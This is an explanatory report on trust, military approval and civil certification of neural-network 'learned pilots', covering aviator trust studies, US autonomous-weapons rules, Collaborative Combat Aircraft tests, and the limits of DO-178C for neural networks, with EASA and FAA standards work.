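Ranes and colleagues found that aviators' answers to a questionnaire, the easiest way to measure trust, did not predict what they did. The 17 active-duty Army aviators in the study averaged nearly 2,200 flight hours. Each did four trials of about five minutes at a desktop computer, doing four jobs at once: monitoring systems, handling communications, tracking a target and managing resources. They could hand any of the jobs to automation, either unprompted or when a message suggested it. The automation was 70% reliable in two trials and 90% reliable in the other two.

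Before the trials, the aviators answered six questions about how much they generally trust automation. After each trial, they rated the automation they had just used on a 12-item checklist. Those who generally trusted automation more gave higher ratings, but neither score predicted how long they kept the automation on, how often they handed over a job unprompted, or how often they followed a prompt.

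Whether the aviators handed over a task depended more on which task it was. They handed over resource management in 59 of the 68 trials and target tracking in 51, but communications in only 25 and system monitoring in 24. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they reported a heavier workload. Scores were about one point higher for each extra 10% of the time the aviators used automation, but their reported workload was no lower.

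With only 17 people, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between trust and use. In a sample that small, a simple correlation has to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Attitudes may still matter, but the results are a good reason not to infer behaviour from a questionnaire alone.

The aviators also used the automation about as much at 70% reliability as at 90%. This may be poor calibration, since the researchers set reliability by changing how quickly and accurately the automation worked, which might be hard to notice in five minutes. But constant use could also have been correct by Okamura and Yamada's definitions. If an aviator with four jobs would succeed at one of them only 60% of the time, they should hand that job to the automation at either reliability level. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers would have needed each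 aviator's unaided success rate on each job under the same load.

The finding might not hold in a jet, because the automation was a set of programmed aids for a computer task and no lives depended on it. Still, the finding makes it risky to assume that pilots who say they trust a learned pilot will let it fly without intervening, or that those who say they don't will watch it closely.

### Trust in automatic collision avoidance

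Auto GCAS, already in use on the F-16, takes control from the pilot to pull the aircraft up before it hits the ground. Pilots can switch it off, so it protects only those who trust it enough to leave it on. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base about why they trusted the system.

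The pilots trusted the system mainly because it rarely interfered when they did not need it. They had also seen it work in testing, and it recovers the aircraft as a pilot would have. They liked the two arrows on the head-up display that move towards each other as a recovery approaches, because the arrows let them anticipate it.

Lyons and colleagues also warn about over-trust: a pilot who believes the system will always save the aircraft may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool. The arrows could make this worse. They help pilots anticipate a recovery, but they also show how close to the ground the aircraft can go, which a reckless pilot could use to fly with less safety margin.

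These were test pilots who knew the system unusually well, so squadron pilots might have answered differently, and interviews cannot show how often anyone misused it. Still, this is evidence about a real system in a real aircraft. It is less clear how much of it applies to learned pilots. Auto GCAS has one job and seldom acts, so a pilot can easily recognise a false alarm. A learned pilot acts all the time, and a strange turn might be a mistake or a good idea. Developers could train it to fly in familiar ways so that pilots trust it more, but it might then lose some of its advantage. Falco, for example, won many of its fights with head-on attacks that human pilots avoid.

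### Comparing trust with reliability

The experiments provide fairly good evidence that researchers can record how a pilot divides attention, responds to a display and decides to take over, but much less evidence about whether the pilot was right to do so. Highland and colleagues measured trust but left it to later work to classify it as appropriate trust, over-trust or under-trust. SoarTech had also modelled pilots' trust from their behaviour and physiology, according to Halldale's *DARPA Selects SoarTech to Measure Human* (2021), and the next step was to compare that trust with what the dogfighting programs could do.

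That comparison requires a value of $P_{\text{auto}}$ for the version of the agent on board, in the situation the pilot is facing. On the X-62A, developers could replace a network within hours. A pilot who has learned over ten flights when to worry about one version may misjudge the next.

A display that shows an estimated chance of winning has the same problem. Testers could check it by counting the wins on 100 occasions when it showed 75%. If the estimate is right, they should usually see about 66 to 84 wins. But a display that passes this test against familiar opponents could still be far too optimistic against a new one, and a pilot who followed it would trust the agent too much and have no way of knowing.

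Javorsek wanted to collect much more evidence by using crewed aircraft to test autonomy, with whole squadrons flying thousands of hours under human supervision. Those flights could help show whether pilots' trust is well calibrated if testers recorded what happened around each takeover. Testers could start a simulation from the moment the pilot took the controls and let the agent continue. The takeover was probably unnecessary if the agent recovers safely, and probably right if it crashes. Testers would also have to search the recordings for dangerous moments when the pilot should have taken over but didn't, since a count of takeovers would miss them.

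## How do armed forces decide that a learned pilot is ready for service?

In the United States, a learned pilot may need three separate approvals before it can fight, and passing one stage is weak evidence that it will pass the next. Engineers decide whether the aircraft carrying it may fly, and testers judge whether the system works in realistic operations. If the weapon can choose its own targets, senior officials normally have to approve that too.

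### Permission to fly

Each US service approves its own aircraft. In the Air Force, a senior engineer called the technical airworthiness authority checks the design against a handbook of criteria for the structure, engines, flight controls and software. If an aircraft doesn't meet the criteria, its programme has to describe the remaining risk, and the more serious the risk, the more senior the official who has to sign for it.

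In April 2024, Valpiani raised concern that no pathway existed for certifying an aircraft controlled by machine learning, Breaking Defense reported. Learned pilots had been flying the X-62A for over a year by then, but their approval depended on the safety trips and the two people on board. A certification pathway would have to specify what evidence about the network itself is enough.

The Air Force does not appear to have published one since. Civil authorities are working on the problem under their own rules. The VENOM F-16s still carry a pilot who can switch the agent off, but uncrewed combat aircraft have no safety pilot, which makes the problem harder to postpone.

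### Two kinds of software in one aircraft

The Air Force's main project of this kind is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), a family of uncrewed jets meant to fight alongside crewed fighters. Officials want 500 autonomous aircraft in service by 2032, according to *Northrop Grumman’s YFQ-48A CCA completes first fully autonomous flight* (Stassis, 2026).

The Air Force divides a CCA's software in two. The aircraft's manufacturer supplies the flight software, which keeps the jet stable and handles take-off and landing. Another company supplies the *mission autonomy*, which chooses routes and tactics and sends its commands through a government-owned interface. Shield AI, for instance, has supplied mission autonomy for Anduril's YFQ-44A, and Collins Aerospace has supplied it for General Atomics' YFQ-42A.

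Separating the flight software from the mission autonomy helps with airworthiness in the same way as run-time assurance, because engineers can check the flight software conventionally and treat the mission autonomy as untrusted. But flight software that enforces limits on speed and load will not prevent an attack on the wrong aircraft if the attack stays within those limits.

The tests have moved quickly. The YFQ-44A made its first flight in October 2025, which Anduril emphasised was semi-autonomous (Losey, 2025, *Anduril's drone wingman begins flight tests*). A year later, an F-22 took tactical control of a YFQ-44A in the air (Singsit, 2026, *F-22 directs YFQ-44A drone in airborne autonomy test*). In November 2026, Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCAs) flew in formation for the first time and carried out tactics for combat beyond visual range, using Shield AI's Hivemind software (Stassis,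 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*). Trevithick reported in September 2026 that the Air Force also planned to include CCAs in Emerald Flag, a large exercise with crewed aircraft (*USAF's Fighter Drones To Make Debut In A Large Scale Exercise*).

The latest step was a missile launch at a digital target. Stassis (2026), in *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition*, reported on 1 December that the jet had fired a radar-guided AIM-120 missile from its internal weapons bay over the Mojave Desert. A launch like this can show that the missile leaves the bay cleanly and that the firing commands work, but not that the aircraft would find and correctly identify a real opponent or that the missile would hit one.

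It is also unclear how much these flights show about learned pilots. Shield AI trained its dogfighting agents with reinforcement learning, but Hivemind is a broader product, and a formation flight could rely mostly on hand-written rules.

### Testing in realistic operations

Each service has its own organisation for operational testing, separate from the office that develops the system. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these organisations. Congress created the director's office in 1983 so that someone without a stake in a programme would report on it. The director approves the operational test plans for major programmes and evaluates the results, but does not decide what to buy.

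The office issued its manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems on 9 December 2024, the same day the Department of Defense issued a general policy on operational testing, *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024). As issued, the manual left out reinforcement learning, the method used to train most of the pilots described so far.

Learned pilots still had to be tested despite that omission. The Pentagon's separate policy on autonomous weapons requires rigorous developmental and operational tests for any weapon that uses AI, whichever route the programme takes to buy it. The testers of a learned pilot would therefore know what they had to show but would have no official procedure for showing it.

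Guidebooks fill part of the gap. Manuals set out what the Department of Defense requires and guidebooks explain how to do it, according to slides on test policy from CSIAC (2025), a defence information centre. The department's guidebook *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) recommends testing for calibrated trust, emergent behaviour and teamwork between people and machines while the design can still change, to avoid costly rework.

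The National Academies' 2023 report found that the Air Force lacked a standard way of testing AI. It recommended that the service put one senior leader in charge of AI testing, test continuously from design through to operations, and have specialists attack its AI systems as an enemy would. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, wants programme offices to talk to testers and operators early and to keep revising their performance measures, because technical scores may not correspond to performance in operations. Shield AI ran into this problem when pilots objected to its agent's aggressive flying.

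In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the operational test office from 94 staff to 46 and ended its contractor support. He argued that the office was doing redundant work that the law did not require. The Pentagon's weapons policy still relies on the office to set standards for realistic testing, approve plans and decide which changes need new tests. With about half the staff, it could do all of this only if the people it lost were redundant or if it did the work less thoroughly.

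### Permission to choose targets

The Department of Defense sets out its policy on autonomous weapons in *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued the first version in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive defines an *autonomous* weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A *semi-autonomous* weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected.

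Under these definitions, a program can fly nearly all of a dogfight without making the aircraft an autonomous weapon, because the test is who selects the target, regardless of how predictable the software is. If a person picks the opponent, the program may track it, manoeuvre against it and choose when to fire. The person can also pick a group, such as a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not every aircraft of a certain model. An agent like Falco, which learned all its moves in training, could count as semi-autonomous, while a short hand-written program that picked its own targets would not. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues that people still cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

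An autonomous weapon normally needs approval twice, before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must agree both times. The under secretary for research and engineering must also agree before development, and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

The first review mostly examines the design and the test plans. By the second, the reviewers must verify that:

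- tests covered realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do;
- commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force";
- somebody will monitor the weapon for changes in its surroundings, its data and the way people use it;
- engineers can reprogram it quickly if it misbehaves;
- lawyers have reviewed it.

The directive sets no maximum failure rate, but it requires evidence in proportion to the possible consequences of attacking something by mistake. The under secretary for research oversees the setting of minimum thresholds. Since 2023, the directive has required tests to "provide sufficient confidence" that a weapon works as expected, whereas the older text required them to "ensure" it. Scharre (2023), an expert on autonomous weapons at CNAS, calls this a softer requirement. It is also more realistic, because no feasible number of flights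 could ensure that a learned pilot never fails.

Several kinds of weapon need no senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt, so a CCA that fires only at targets a person has selected could enter service without it. Supervised systems that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles against *materiel* targets (equipment, not people) are also exempt, and a CCA that shot down incoming missiles might qualify. The deputy secretary can also waive the reviews for urgent military need. Tests, exercises and experiments do not count as fielding, so none of the 2026 flights would have needed the second approval.

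Outsiders cannot tell how strict the reviews are. Breaking Defense reported that, as of 2019, no weapon had been required to go through one. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that the Pentagon has revealed little about how it applies the policy to particular weapons.

The policy may soon change. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence in the National Security Enterprise* (2026), a presidential memorandum signed on 5 June, required the Pentagon to update the directive by 3 September and review it every year. No new version appears to have come out by early December. In July, a Senate panel approved its own rules, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*.

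### Testing again after retraining

A learned pilot passes review with one set of weights, but developers will want to retrain it when opponents change their tactics or a fault appears. The directive encourages retraining by requiring tests of how quickly engineers can reprogram a weapon's algorithms with new data. It also requires new tests after a change, to check that critical safety features still work. If the algorithms differ so much that the weapon falls outside its earlier approval, both senior reviews start again.

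The rules for deciding how much to retest suit conventional software better than neural networks. They refer to a weapon's *operating states* and to a table of possible transitions between them. In a simple hand-written program, the states might be "patrol", "intercept" and "return to base". A new state needs its own tests, and a change to the transitions may require retesting the whole system.

Retraining can leave that table unchanged. The aircraft still moves from patrol to intercept in the same circumstances, but the network now flies the intercept differently. Testers could call this a revised state and test it, but the directive does not specify how different the flying has to be to count, or when new weights amount to a substantially different algorithm. A cautious tester would treat every retrained network as revised until the results showed otherwise.

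Checking even for a modest loss of skill takes many fights. Suppose the old version wins 80% of its engagements, and testers want to know if the new one has dropped to 75%. With the usual 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the drop, the number of independent engagements needed for each version is about

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.3475}{0.0025} \approx 1{,}100$$

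where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the two win rates. At ten engagements a flight, that is 110 flights per version. A simulator can run 1,100 engagements in minutes, and the directive calls for automated tools of this kind whenever feasible.

Testers can learn more from the same runs by starting the old and new versions of an agent from identical situations and examining each fight that the old version won and the new one lost. A retrained agent might win more often overall but have started flying into the ground when attacked from below. Testers would probably see this in the newly lost fights, but not in the average win rate.

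For a CCA, separating flight software from mission autonomy should reduce retesting. If only the tactical network changes, engineers must gather new evidence about tactics, but they can keep their earlier evidence about the flight software as long as the new network doesn't push it into conditions they never tested. The White House memorandum also requires that suppliers be unable to make material changes to an AI system that forces depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. That would presumably cover new weights.

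### A named officer in Britain

In Britain, the decision rests with a senior officer called a *duty holder*, who is personally accountable for the risk to life from a type of aircraft. The officer needs a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the aircraft is safe enough for a stated use, and must stop the flying if the risk becomes unacceptable. The Military Aviation Authority regulates military flying independently of the people who buy and operate the aircraft. It was founded in 2010 after an inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod patrol aircraft and its crew of 14.

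This system gives a duty holder who receives a retrained agent a strong reason to ask which parts of the old safety argument still hold, though it does not make the network any easier to understand. In the American reviews, by contrast, three officials share the approval and can pass the matter on to their successors. However, an officer who is personally accountable for accidents, but not for delays in delivering a capability, may be too cautious.

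### Early fielding or independent evidence first

The White House memorandum blames earlier administrations for bureaucracy that slowed the adoption of AI while competitors kept fielding their own, and it orders agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment. Oliverio (2026), in *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare*, reported that Hegseth announced the command in September 2026 partly because the Pentagon's buying system could not keep up with the technology.

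There are good practical reasons to field a system early. Operators find uses and faults that testers miss, and a system that stays on the test range until it is perfect may be obsolete by the time it enters service. Even the test office accepts that speed matters. In slides for a 2024 event, published by the systems engineering research centre SERC (2024), it predicts that the side that can improve its software most quickly and reliably will have the advantage in future wars.

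Critics are concerned about reliability. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who founded the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, has warned that "speed without proper test and evaluation is a catastrophe waiting to happen" (quoted by Puresource News). Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) questioned whether 90 days was enough time to analyse how changes to the directive might endanger American troops. He asked how the new version would prevent friendly fire, and warned that an enemy might trick a hastily fielded weapon into causing an incident that made the United States lose its bases or overflight rights in another country.

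The memorandum also requires rigorous testing, so in principle the two sides disagree mainly about when the evidence is needed. That should depend on the kind of failure. If a CCA wastes fuel or loses formation once in 50 flights, early service will reveal the fault quickly and with little harm, and engineers can fix it. If it would fire at a friendly aircraft once in 10,000 engagements, a peacetime squadron will probably never see the fault, and the first evidence of it could be a death. Monitoring after fielding cannot replace earlier tests for failures of this second kind.

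One compromise is to field the aircraft before enabling its riskiest functions. A CCA could enter service carrying only sensors, and the weapons directive does not cover unarmed aircraft. Squadrons would collect thousands of hours of evidence about its engines, radio links and formation flying, but would learn much less about whether it picks the right target. Testers would still have to examine target selection separately before anyone armed the aircraft.

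## Can a neural network be certified under civil aviation rules?

A civil authority could probably approve a small, frozen neural network that gives pilots advice, but not yet one that flies the aircraft. An air force can fly a design that falls short of its criteria if a senior enough official formally accepts the risk, but a civil manufacturer has to show that its equipment meets the published safety rules. For software, manufacturers usually do this by following DO-178C, which assumes that people decide what a program should do before they write it.

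### How DO-178C works

RTCA, the standards body that accepted ACAS X, published DO-178C in 2011. Applicants first work out how bad the consequences of a software failure would be, and this severity determines the software's *design assurance level*:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition in each decision, shown to affect the result by itself |
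| B | Hazardous | Every outcome of each decision |
| C | Major | Every statement |
| D | Minor | No minimum |
| E | No safety effect | No minimum |

Engineers then break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can turn them directly into code. They keep records linking every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. This is called *traceability*, and it works in both directions, so a reviewer can also start from any line of code and find the requirement it serves.

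Suppose a system must warn the crew when the aircraft is below 500 feet with its landing gear up. The code might be

```
if altitude < 500 and gear_is_up:
    sound_warning()
```

Testers write tests from the requirement, then measure how much of the code those tests ran, which is called *structural coverage*. One test at 300 feet with the gear up runs both lines, which is enough for Level C. Level B also needs a test in which the decision is false, such as 800 feet with the gear down.

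If the programmer had typed "or" instead of "and", both of those tests would still pass. Level A requires *modified condition/decision coverage*, which shows that each condition can change the result while the other stays the same. That takes three tests: 300 feet with the gear up, 800 feet with the gear up, and 300 feet with the gear down. With "or" in the code, the last two would set off false warnings and expose the mistake.

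Coverage also reveals code that no requirement calls for. If a programmer had added a line that silenced the warning below 56 feet, none of the three tests would run it. Coverage would be below 100%, and someone would have to find a requirement for the line or delete it.

### Full coverage from one test

A very small network can do the same job. Let $h$ be the altitude in thousands of feet, and let $g$ be 1 if the gear is up and 0 if it is down. The network has two neurons and one output:

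$$z_1 = g - h - 0.5, \qquad z_2 = 0.1 - h$$

$$y = \max(0, z_1) - 10\,\max(0, z_2)$$

The network warns when $y$ is positive. At 300 feet with the gear up, $z_1$ is 0.2, $z_2$ is −0.2 and $y$ is 0.2, so the network correctly warns.

That single test covers all of the network's code. A program calculates every neuron by running the same few lines in a loop. The only decision, apart from when to end the loop, is whether $z$ is above zero. In this test, $z$ is above zero for the first neuron and below zero for the second, so the test takes both branches and achieves full coverage, even at Level A.

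Yet the network has a dangerous fault. At 20 feet with the gear up, $z_1$ is 0.48, $z_2$ is 0.08 and $y$ is −0.32, so there is no warning. The network gives no warning whenever the aircraft is below about 56 feet with its gear up. This is the same exception that the programmer added, but here it is in the weights, which are used in every calculation, so there is no unused line for coverage to find.

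A sensible tester might well try 20 feet, but the coverage figure would not show the need for it. Researchers have proposed stricter measures, such as testing every combination of neurons that are on (above zero) and off. Even this could miss the fault in this network. Both neurons are on when the fault occurs, but they are also on when the network correctly warns at 80 feet, so a tester who picked 80 feet would count that combination as covered. The number of combinations also doubles with each extra neuron.

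In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer agree that a single test can give 100% coverage of a neural network. They work for the manufacturers Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, which all want to certify networks. Collins Aerospace had already said in a 2023 presentation that coverage cannot detect unintended behaviour in a network or show that its training data were insufficient.

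Traceability also fails, because engineers can't trace a weight of −10 to any requirement. According to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (July 2024), designers can't derive detailed requirements for a learned function from higher-level ones, because the learned function replaces those detailed requirements. They can still use conventional methods to check that the code computes the network correctly. DO-178C therefore covers implementing the weights on the aircraft's computer, but not deriving them from the aircraft's needs.

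### Deterministic but not specified

People often blame these difficulties on networks being non-deterministic, meaning the same input can give different outputs. The European standards body EUROCAE describes AI as having "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities" on the page for its AI committee, *WG-114*.

A frozen network is deterministic, or can be made so. The gear-warning network, for example, gives −0.32 at 20 feet every time. Training involves chance, and some policies choose actions partly at random while they learn, but developers can remove that randomness when they freeze the weights. The FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which is fixed and deterministic in service, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing, and gives learning AI a much lower priority.

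Hardware can still cause small variations, as Lockheed Martin's team found when its dogfighting network gave slightly different outputs on different graphics processors. Computers round numbers after each step, so the order of the steps can change the result. In common 32-bit arithmetic, starting with 100 million, adding 1 and then subtracting 100 million gives 0, but subtracting before adding gives 1. An avionics developer can prevent these variations by fixing the processor and the order of calculation.

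Determinism lets testers repeat a failure and accident investigators replay one. It doesn't make the function right, or show what the function does at an altitude nobody has tried. The harder problem is that a training program inferred the function from data. A reviewer can't question the decision to stop the gear warning at 56 feet, because nobody made that decision.

### The gaps in existing standards

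In 2019, EUROCAE and the engineering standards body SAE International set up a joint committee on AI. Its first publication, *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (SAE AIR6988, 2021), assesses whether existing standards for aircraft software, hardware and systems are compatible with machine learning. Bezzecchi and colleagues summarise the concerns it raises.

The existing standards are written for specifications in words or models, and don't cover one that consists partly of data. If a network is trained to find runways, a reviewer has little to check between the requirement ("find the runway") and the network's weights. The training data supply some of the missing detail, but the standards don't provide a way to judge whether the data are complete, correct and representative. Gaps in the data can cause unintended behaviour that the usual tests are bad at finding, and engineers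 may not be able to explain a strange output if one appears.

Conventional aircraft equipment normally supplies a value within a stated tolerance or signals a fault. A neural network that is right 99% of the time might do neither the other 1% of the time, so the aircraft systems that use its output have to allow for errors that come without a fault signal.

### A network that finds the runway centre line

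The joint committee is writing a standard to fill these gaps, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has developed similar ideas in concept papers, which set objectives for applicants but are not yet definitive guidance. The committee and EASA both use the term *learning assurance* for showing that developers have found and corrected errors in the learning process, and that the network performs well enough on inputs it has not seen.

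*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a study by GE researchers for the FAA, describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft in the middle of the runway after touchdown. It has three cameras, each with its own neural network that estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its angle to that line. The flight management system combines the estimates and the autopilot steers. The researchers assumed Level A because a failure could be catastrophic whether or not a pilot could override the system.

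**The operational design domain** is the set of conditions in which the network should work. For this system, it might cover dry, paved runways with a painted centre line, in daylight, at speeds up to 100 knots, with a clean camera in a fixed position. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (mefby, 2026), a blog summary of EASA's latest concept paper, reports that the agency calls the domain a "proxy" for traceability. Reviewers who can't trace an output to a requirement can still check whether the input was within the stated limits. This is a much weaker check, because a network can be wrong well inside its domain.

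**Data requirements** list what the data must contain to cover that domain. The network in this example comes from a public data set of 179,327 training images and 26,396 test images. All of them show one runway at one airport in a flight simulator, seen through a camera on the right wing of a simulated Cessna. The set would fail any requirement to cover worn paint, rain or a second runway. It also lacks views from the proposed aircraft's other two cameras, on the nose and left wing. The GE researchers used the data to try out a method of arguing for safety and did not propose flying the resulting network.

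The images do cover four kinds of light, and the results differ greatly between them. The score below adds up squared errors, so lower is better:

| Trained on | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

The network trained on morning images was excellent on other morning images but useless at night. Training on all the data helped a lot, but the resulting network still scored four to six times worse at night than by day. Its average over all the test images would be about 6.4, which doesn't represent its performance at either time. The score also combines errors in metres with errors in degrees, so a tester could not use it to check a requirement such as "within one metre of the true position".

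**Generalisation** is how well the network does on inputs it has not seen. EASA wants applicants to put a number on it. One way is to count a test image as a failure if the network's position is more than a metre out. If the $n$ test images are independent random samples from the domain, and the developers did not use them to train or choose the network, then with 95% confidence

$$p \le \hat p + \sqrt{\frac{\ln 20}{2n}}$$

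where $\hat p$ is the share of test images that failed and $p$ is the true failure rate. With 26,396 images, the last term is 0.0075. If the network failed on 1% of the test images, it would fail on at most about 1.75% of new ones.

The formula works for any network, even one whose weights can't be interpreted, but its conditions are hard to meet. The simulator took one image a second, and consecutive images look alike, so the 26,396 images contain less information than the same number of independent ones. The bound also would not apply to a different runway. Finally, the bound is based on images rather than landings. An error on one image might be harmless because another image soon follows, but skid marks that look like a centre line could cause errors on many in a row.

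**Hazard assessment** considers how these errors would affect the aircraft. Each network has a filter that discards images unlike those in training. Although a missing answer is safer than a wrong one in many systems, Paul and colleagues rate both as catastrophic if they affect all three cameras, since the aircraft could not steer safely either way. The filter therefore can't make up for poor performance at night. The designer would have to improve the network, provide another way to find the centre line or forbid night landings. The three cameras guard against a dirty lens, but three networks trained on the same images could misread the same runway in the same way.

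**The deployed network** also has to perform as well as the trained one. Developers train on powerful computers, then convert the network to run on an aircraft's smaller processor, often rounding its weights to save memory. EASA expects them to document each change and show that it does not make the network worse. *CoDANN II* (2021), a joint study by EASA and the Swiss company Daedalean, lists as a fundamental requirement that performance guarantees still hold after the conversion.

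The software that prepares the images matters as much as the weights. In the example, it crops each picture, shrinks it to 128 by 256 pixels and divides it into 128 boxes of 256 pixels. It then averages the 16 brightest pixels in each box to help preserve the white paint. If the aircraft's software averaged all 256 pixels instead, the centre line would look fainter than it did in training, and the network might miss it even if every weight was correct. The draft of ED-324 therefore treats a model and its data processing as a single unit, the *machine learning constituent*. Developers can run the same raw images through the training version and the aircraft version and compare the outputs.

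Flight tests with other runways give better evidence about generalisation than any of these simulated images. Daedalean and the FAA ran such tests on a network that guides light aircraft to land. According to AVweb's *Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA*, the system identified runways both inside and outside its training data.

### Can a good process stand in for evidence about the network?

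ED-324 concentrates on how developers build a network. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about this emphasis and wants more attention to the finished product. The FAA expects applicants to set measurable requirements for the deployed network and show that it meets them. These requirements would cover how accurate the network's outputs are, how large its errors are likely to be in use, and how much an output changes when an input changes slightly. Applicants would also have to consider what happens outside the operational design domain.

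Conventional certification already relies heavily on process. Nobody can fly software long enough to measure a catastrophic failure rate of one in a billion hours, so DO-178C requires a disciplined process and does not assign the software a failure rate. But that process produces a requirement for every line of code, which a reviewer can check against the finished program.

The records behind a network stop at the training run. El Hariry and colleagues found that the same training recipe can produce very different policies, but an auditor who looked only at the process would rate them all the same. Supervised training usually varies less, but good data and careful records still don't establish how a network with a particular set of weights will behave.

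However, tests of the finished network depend on those records. A score on 26,396 images means little if they are near copies of the training images, and testers can find that out only from a record of where the images came from. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) argues that a model's behaviour cannot be separated from the data and learning process behind it. This is a good reason to keep the records, but the network itself still needs to be tested.

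How much tests can show also depends on the severity of a failure. For aircraft systems as a whole, authorities usually limit major failures to about one in 100,000 flight hours and minor ones to about one in 1,000. If those limits applied to a network, the rule of three would require 300,000 failure-free hours for Level C (major failures) but only 3,000 for Level D (minor failures). A manufacturer could fly 3,000 hours, so tests of behaviour could provide most of the evidence at Level D. At Level A, neither tests nor process records would be enough, and formal verification could help only with properties that engineers can write down.

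Much of the industry sides with the FAA. In Autonomy Global's *Certifying the Future*, an engineer describing Collins Aerospace's work with the agency says the company verifies a feature by its behaviour and its effect on safety, regardless of the type of software. The Aerospace Industries Association, a US trade group, wants regulators to focus on "end safety goals" and recognise each other's findings. Manufacturers have an interest in avoiding a second set of process rules and in not certifying the same network twice.

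The FAA and NASA are also studying an approach called Overarching Properties, which the GE researchers used for their runway system. An applicant can use any convincing evidence to argue that a product has three properties. *Intent* means that the developers defined the right behaviour, *correctness* means that the product behaves that way in foreseeable conditions, and *innocuity* means that anything else it does is harmless. The small gear-warning network fails on innocuity because its second neuron serves no requirement and cancels a warning. The FAA considers innocuity the largest challenge for AI.

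### Where the rules stand

None of the main documents was both final and applicable to reinforcement learning in early December 2026:

| Document | Reinforcement learning | Status |
|---|---|---|
| ED-324 / ARP6983, first issue | Excluded | Draft, due 31 December 2026 |
| EASA's first proposed rules | Left for later | Comments closed in March 2026 |
| EASA's second proposed rules | Not known | Planned for 2026, still to come in September |
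| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Not fully covered | Published in March 2024, not binding |
| EASA concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Included | Comments closed on 12 August 2026 |
| FAA roadmap, Version I | No specific guidance | Published in July 2024 |

ED-324 is late. In August 2025, the joint SAE International and EUROCAE committee was aiming for June 2026, according to its slides, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). It was then working through about 1,800 comments from a first ballot. EUROCAE's target is now the end of December, and the committee next meets on 7 December.

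The standard's first issue, which has not yet been published, will cover only frozen networks trained by supervised learning, in which each training example comes with the right answer, and only up to Level C. If a hazard assessment gives a higher level, the applicant can't use the standard. SAE International and EUROCAE plan to add reinforcement learning in a second issue. EUROCAE expects the next step, an analysis of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in June 2027.

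EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposal gives detailed specifications for trustworthy AI. It covers supervised learning and unsupervised learning, which looks for patterns in data without being given the right answers. *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* (Unmanned Airspace) reports that reinforcement learning will be covered later. A second proposal will apply the general specifications to particular areas of aviation. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that EASA had not yet responded to the comments on the first proposal.

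The rules also depend on how much authority the AI has. EASA's Level 1 covers systems that assist a person, Level 2 covers systems that can act while a person supervises, and Level 3 covers systems that act with little or no real-time human intervention. The first proposed rules cover only Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA (2026) released Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper, which adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning. This is the first of these documents to address something like a learned pilot, but it is still draft guidance, at least one rulemaking step away from a requirement that an applicant could meet.

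Proposed Issue 03 also contains a new provision, according to mefby, under which an AI that demonstrably makes flying safer overall could qualify for an assurance level one step lower than usual, unless its failure would be catastrophic. Existing practice considers only the harm from a failure and gives no credit for accidents prevented. However, an applicant would need good evidence of the benefit before the system had flown much.

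The FAA has not proposed comparable rules. It handles projects individually and plans to generalise from them. In its roadmap, the agency scheduled papers on particular uses of AI for early 2026 but set no date for formal guidance. It also suggested that the United States and other countries might agree on methods for highly critical learned systems in three to five years, or between 2027 and 2029. The agency does not appear to have published a second version of the roadmap.

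### What an authority could approve now

The clearest precedent is a network from Collins Aerospace that recommends a cruising altitude. The FAA agreed in writing on how Collins could show that the network complies with the rules. The network is small and frozen, it is rated only Level D, and the pilot can ignore its advice. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that Collins and the FAA deliberately chose such a harmless function so they could concentrate on what evidence is needed to certify a network.

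The Collins network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs much more computing. Testers can run that algorithm on any flight and compare its answers with the network's, so in effect they have a complete specification. Few uses of machine learning have one, which makes this network a much easier case for certification than one that finds runways in photographs.

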